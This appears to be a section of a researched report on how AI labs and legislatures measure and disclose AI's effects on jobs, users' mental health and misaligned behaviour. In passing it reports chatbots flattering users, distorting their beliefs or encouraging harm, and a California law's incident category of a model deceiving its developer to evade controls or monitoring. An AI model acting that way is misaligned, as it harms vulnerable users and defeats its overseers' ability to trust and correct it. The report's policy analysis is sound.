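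Payroll data still does not prove that AI was the cause. Morgan Frank, a researcher at Case Western Reserve University, told the Guardian that the job market for AI-exposed work had deteriorated before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Frank also mentioned companies cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic, and bosses crediting AI for layoffs they might have made anyway, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues can partly answer these objections because they controlled for shocks to individual firms and got similar results when they excluded technology companies. But those checks would not remove the effect of a slump that had already begun in the same occupations across many firms.

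Researchers can also combine a lab's usage data with data on outcomes. Edlich and Slok (2026), at the investment firm Apollo, did this in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They used the Index to identify occupations with heavy Claude use, then compared wage and employment changes after 2023 in those occupations with changes in others. Real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in the heavy-use occupations, with no detectable effect on employment.

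This is nearly the opposite of what the payroll study found. The method may explain part of the conflict, since an average for a whole occupation can hide losses among its youngest workers, but it does not explain the different findings on pay. Edlich and Slok also found their largest effect among service workers, although some service jobs, such as preparing food, rarely appear in Claude's logs. Anything else that slowed pay in those occupations after 2023 would look like an effect of AI in their analysis.

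Anthropic's economists have been cautious about AI's overall effect on work. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory introduced a measure called observed exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude. They compared it with the share that language models could do in theory, which Anthropic put at 94 percent for computer and mathematical occupations. They found a 14 percent drop in hiring of young workers into exposed occupations, but it was barely statistically significant, as TechInformed reported. Some of the young workers who weren't hired might have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school.

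In July McCrory wrote that Anthropic did not "see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" so far, according to Fortune (2026). Unemployment stood at 4.2 percent in June. Yet that same month Anthropic had cited the payroll study as a sign of weaker employment growth for entry-level workers in exposed occupations. Both can be true because young people in those occupations are a small part of the labor market. The unemployment rate also excludes people who aren't looking for work, such as a graduate who gives up and returns to university.

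### Hiring at Anthropic and its customers

Anthropic has outcome data about one employer, itself. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combined employment records with logs of AI use, surveys and interviews. Junior employees made up 27 percent of technical hires in early 2025 and 9 percent in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that their share of technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent.

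A smaller percentage of junior staff does not mean that Anthropic employs fewer of them. The company tripled in size in a year and added technical jobs, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. If the technical staff had also tripled, the number of juniors would have doubled, from 21 in a group of 100 to 42 in a group of 300. The change would be much more worrying at a company that was not growing, because a smaller share there would mean fewer junior jobs.

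There is some direct evidence that AI caused the shift. In an internal Anthropic survey in April, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Anthropic also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and the adopters' code output rose substantially. But the researchers acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random times, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum. Some may have started using agents just as they began a project that needed a lot of code.

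The most quoted figure was that, by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. This is a poor measure of replaced labor because one person can run several agents at once, and agents do some work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Agents also spent about 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a human to respond.

Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, objected that the study came from "a company that wants to sell shares" and that no independent auditor had assessed it, according to Bot Mutiny, which cited the Guardian. Anthropic filed to go public ten days after publishing the study. The objection is fair, and the company could answer much of it by letting an outside economist check the employment records. The study is still worth considering because very few employers publish anything like it.

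For *Working with AI*, published in November 2026, Anthropic interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Interviews with a lab's own customers cannot show how common this is, but the pattern matches both the payroll study and Anthropic's own experience. Reduced hiring also makes AI's effect on jobs harder to see, since a company that never advertises a job has no layoff to report.

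### What OpenAI and Microsoft have released

Other companies have published usage data. In July 2025, Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft released the paper *Working with AI*. They matched 200,000 Bing Copilot conversations to work activities in O*NET, and separated what the user was trying to do from what the chatbot did. For example, a person trying to fix a printer is doing repairs, while the chatbot is giving advice. The Index's split between automation and augmentation does not capture that difference.

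OpenAI followed in September 2025 with *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji and colleagues, including the Harvard economist David Deming. It found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 percent to more than 70 percent of use in about a year. On Claude, personal conversations made up only about 35 percent of chat and Cowork use on weekdays in the spring of 2026. The dates and methods differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a government relying on one lab's figures would get a skewed idea of how people use AI. Neither paper tracked whether workers kept their jobs, a basic limitation they share with the Index.

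### Clark and the Anthropic Institute

Clark went on to lead the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside the company. Its stated goal is to "tell the world what we're learning" about the challenges of advanced AI. One question on its agenda is how people will become experts if AI takes over the junior work that paralegals, analysts and programmers used to learn from. Another is whether workers can keep any influence over the changes.

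In June 2026 Clark and Marina Favaro wrote in an Institute report, *When AI builds itself*, that Claude had produced more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The State of AI pointed out that this figure measures code and implies nothing definite about staffing. Anthropic's technical workforce was growing, but others soon repeated the figure as if it were the share of engineers who had switched to working through agents.

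That same month, Anthropic pledged $200 million for research. The money could help cover the costs that made the August pilot hard to repeat, but it would not by itself give economists access to employer and payroll company records.

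## Mental health, public concerns and laws that force disclosure

Labs have published less about users' mental health than about their work. The most informative figures came two weeks after Clark's essay, on 27 October 2025, when OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave these rates:

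| Possible sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some users show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. For suicide, the definition behind the message figure is wider than the one behind the user figure because it includes implicit signs.

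Platformer, a technology newsletter, applied the percentages to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. It estimated that 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania and that 1.2 million had conversations suggesting plans to harm themselves.

These usage figures don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill. Any group of 800 million people includes many who would be in crisis anyway, and some of them may turn to a chatbot because of it. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or compare them with similar people who don't use one.

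OpenAI also said a model update had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 percent in conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide, and by about 80 percent in those about emotional reliance. It did not say how common such responses had been in ordinary use, so a 65 percent cut could mean a fall from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. Experts also disagree about what counts as a failure. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time.

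### Why the rates are hard to measure

Suppose 1,000 of a million users are in crisis, and a lab's detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 900 people correctly and 999 wrongly. The lab would report 1,899 people, or 0.19 percent of users, when the true rate is 0.1 percent.

A lab that knows its detector's error rates can correct for them. It subtracts the false-flag rate from the share of users flagged, then divides the result by the catch rate minus the false-flag rate. Here, (0.1899% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) gives the true 0.1 percent. But the lab needs to know the false-flag rate very precisely. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.15 percent of the other users while the lab believed it was 0.1 percent, the corrected estimate would be about 0.16 percent, more than 50 percent too high.

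OpenAI acknowledged the problem in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a rare disease. It published no error rates, so outsiders cannot correct the estimates.

Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that the day after OpenAI's release, the New York Times ran an essay by Steven Adler, who had led safety research projects at OpenAI until late 2024. Adler wanted OpenAI to publish its mental health figures regularly, perhaps every quarter, and regretted that it had given no figures from earlier months for comparison. Regular figures would show the trend even with an imperfect detector, as long as it wrongly flagged about the same share of users each quarter. The method would have to stay the same, though, and OpenAI warned that its future measurements might not be comparable. Whenever it changes the method, it could run the old and new versions on the same conversations to account for the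 difference.

OpenAI's next two updates did not repeat the estimates. In February, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described parental controls and a planned feature for alerting a trusted contact. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by then, so an unchanged rate of 0.07 percent would have meant about 630,000 people. In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses had improved by 50 percent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Such tests measure how a model handles difficult cases that its developer wrote or selected, but not how often those cases arise.

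OpenAI regularly publishes counts of its child safety reports. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. US law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find. A rise in the count could mean more abuse or better detection, and the count leaves out other harms to children, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to stop eating.

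### Anthropic's studies of emotional use

In June 2025, before Clark's speech, Anthropic reported that Claude resisted what users wanted in fewer than 10 percent of coaching and counseling conversations, usually for safety reasons. Users tended to sound more positive as the conversation went on, which the company took as a sign that Claude does not reinforce negative patterns. A more positive tone is weak evidence about the kind of case that worried Clark, because his friend with manic episodes would probably also sound happier if a chatbot told him that selling everything was a good idea.

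A later study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), supports that doubt. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found a severe risk of this in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users rated the riskier conversations more highly. A lab that judged wellbeing by users' mood or approval could therefore miss the users most at risk.

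In December 2025, Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* described the company's safeguards for conversations about suicide and self-harm, its work to reduce flattery, and Claude's results on tests of both. None of these publications estimates what share of Claude users are in distress each week, so nobody can compare Claude with ChatGPT on that measure.

### Asking people what worries them

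Anthropic's largest effort to find out what people fear about AI, published in March 2026, was a set of interviews that Claude conducted with nearly 81,000 of its users. Their most common worry was that AI gives unreliable answers, and jobs and the loss of human autonomy were also among the top concerns. An AI interviewer can reach far more people than a human team could, and open questions let people raise fears the company had not thought of. But everyone who took part already used Claude and was willing to talk to it about AI.

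In October 2026 Anthropic published surveys of US adults and its own staff. Of the staff who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the adults. Unlike the interviews, the survey of adults could reach people who avoid AI. However, these percentages show what people expect AI to be able to do, rather than what they want to know about its effects.

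Clark had named labor groups, social groups and religious leaders. Unlike a sample of individuals, a union can collect its members' experiences, press for an answer and ask again if the answer is poor. Labs have had some contact with these groups. In July 2025, before the speech, Weingarten's teachers' union announced a training academy with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but its purpose is to teach teachers to use AI. In April 2026 the Washington Post reported that Anthropic had hosted Christian leaders to discuss Claude's moral development. There is little sign that any lab has let such groups choose which data it publishes.

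Unions have had more success with state legislatures. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). From July 2027, California employers will have to give notice when AI is responsible for mass layoffs, and the state will publish a summary every quarter. New York's legislature also passed a bill that would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforces. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) shows that labor leaders were still urging the governor to sign it in late August.

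### Jobs data from employers

In Congress, the closest match to Clark's first demand is the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced on 5 November 2025. Listed companies and federal agencies would have 30 days after each quarter to tell the Labor Department how many people they had:

- laid off, where the layoffs were "substantially due" to AI replacing or automating the work
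- hired because of AI
- decided not to replace, because AI could do the job
- begun retraining because of AI

The department would publish the results within 60 days of the quarter's end and decide which unlisted companies also had to report. Counting jobs left unfilled is a good idea, since evidence from payrolls and Anthropic's customers suggests that reduced hiring is more common than layoffs. But the bill counts only positions that someone recently held, so the data would still leave out junior jobs that an expanding company once would have created but no longer does.

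The bill places the duty on employers, so a frontier lab it covers would report on its own staff, as a bank or supermarket would, and would not have to disclose anything about how customers use its model. Employer reports make sense for counting lost jobs, but they would not by themselves connect those losses to particular uses of AI.

Steven Horsford, Sara Jacobs and James Moylan introduced a House version in June 2026. On 3 December Giella still described the measure as a bill. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and if the bill has not passed by then, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

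The main doubt about the bill is whether employers can tell which job losses AI caused. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, from the research organization Centre for the Governance of AI, asks whether anyone can do this reliably. The Center for Data Innovation's *The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act Will Only Create Confusion* (2025) argues that the results would be inconsistent and of little value. A tool that drafts reports and summarizes meetings may free an employee for other work. If the company later cuts the position, the tool is only one of several possible reasons.

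Employers also have reasons to overreport or underreport layoffs caused by AI. In *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026), published by his office, Congressman Horsford accuses companies of using AI "as cover to push workers out", which would inflate the count. In New York, employers may be underreporting. In 2025 the state began asking employers who file notices of mass layoffs whether AI was a cause, and none cited it in the following year, Giella reports. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts nationwide for which AI was cited as a reason in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of all cuts. The two counts cover different places and kinds of announcement, but it would be surprising if none of those cuts had affected New York. The state's figure of zero probably reflects how employers fill in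 the form more than how often AI contributes to layoffs.

Statistical agencies could study AI's effect on jobs without asking employers why they laid people off. At a Senate hearing in July, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center proposed linking companies' survey answers about AI use to their hiring and wages, and adding occupations to the wage records employers already file, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Economists could then compare companies that adopted AI with similar ones that did not, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

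### A voluntary bill for the labs

Another of Warner's bills does cover labs' usage data. He and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate in April. Under it, AI companies could give the Labor Department totals showing which tasks people use AI for, broken down by place, age group and date. The department would combine the figures in a public database without saying which company supplied them. Senator Warner's office (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the endorsers.

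The bill would make participation voluntary, and federal agencies could not hold a lab's refusal against it. That is far from "force us", although Anthropic did call for mandatory reporting in its jobs framework two months later. Because the data would be combined, no lab would suffer for being the only one to disclose, which may be why rivals support the bill. However, the public also could not tell whether a particular company had left out something important.

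### Mental health rules in California and Washington

California's SB 243 comes closer to forcing disclosure. Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, the day Clark published his essay, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for handling talk of suicide and publish it on their websites. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anthropic has published a protocol on suicide and self-harm for Claude.

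From 1 July 2027, the law requires each operator to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention once a year how many times it referred users to crisis services, and the office will post the data. The number will be hard to interpret, because a company could make more referrals if more users were in distress, if its detector improved or if it started showing a helpline number at any sign of sadness. The law would be more useful if operators also had to report their total number of users, their detector's error rates and the number of people referred, since one person may be referred many times.

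The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, started an inquiry in September 2025, a month before the speech. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and limit harm to children and teenagers who use chatbots as companions. Anthropic was not among them. The companies have to answer the commission but don't have to publish their answers. The commission can publish a report on what it learns, but not the companies' trade secrets.

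Lawsuits can also bring out information. OpenAI said in February that a California court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding. Such cases may reveal in detail what a company knew and what its chatbot told particular people, but they cannot show how common the harm is, because the people who sue are a small and unrepresentative group.

### Misaligned systems

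Lawmakers have gone furthest on Clark's third demand. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, broadly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. Developers write their own frameworks, but the state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its framework up to $1 million per violation.

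Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. This is the part of the law that most directly addresses Clark's worry about misaligned systems. But the reports are confidential, and the public will get only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027.

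New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Neither law targets everyday misalignment such as flattery, though far more people will encounter that than a catastrophe.

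Congress could still override these laws. *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, describes a 269-page House discussion draft that would displace state AI laws and increase federal monitoring of the labor market.

### Objections to compelled disclosure

Privacy is the most serious objection to making labs publish mental health data, because a lab cannot count the people in distress without examining conversations. A reviewer interviewed for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* felt as if she "read people's diaries for a living". OpenAI counted 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026.

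Publishing a total adds little to this risk if the lab already scans conversations for safety reasons, as OpenAI does. SB 243 also bars operators from including personal information in their reports. The objection is stronger for a company that does not scan conversations, because a duty to report could push it to start scanning them. Lawmakers could limit reporting to what companies already detect, but that would reward the companies that look least carefully.

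Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding statistics, since knowing what percentage of users are in distress won't help rivals build anything. The Workforce Transparency Act nevertheless excludes anything an AI company has defined as confidential in its contracts, which would let the company decide what the exception covers. SB 53 handles this better by letting developers remove trade secrets from what they publish but requiring them to describe and justify the removal, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and to keep the full version for five years.

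The cost of disclosure depends on what the law requires. Repeating a fixed count every quarter should be cheaper than running a study with new questions, like Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers. A revenue threshold like SB 53's would spare small AI companies. The Job Impacts Clarity Act has no such threshold for listed companies, so a small listed company would have the same quarterly reporting duty as Amazon.

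The last objection is that compulsory figures can mislead, and a lab can deliberately make them misleading. In the example above, suppose the lab makes its detector less sensitive, so that it catches half as many people in crisis and wrongly flags half as many others. The published rate would fall from 0.19 to about 0.095 percent with no change in anyone's health. An outside auditor could catch this by testing every lab's detector on the same conversations, already labeled by clinicians, and publishing the error rates beside each lab's figures.
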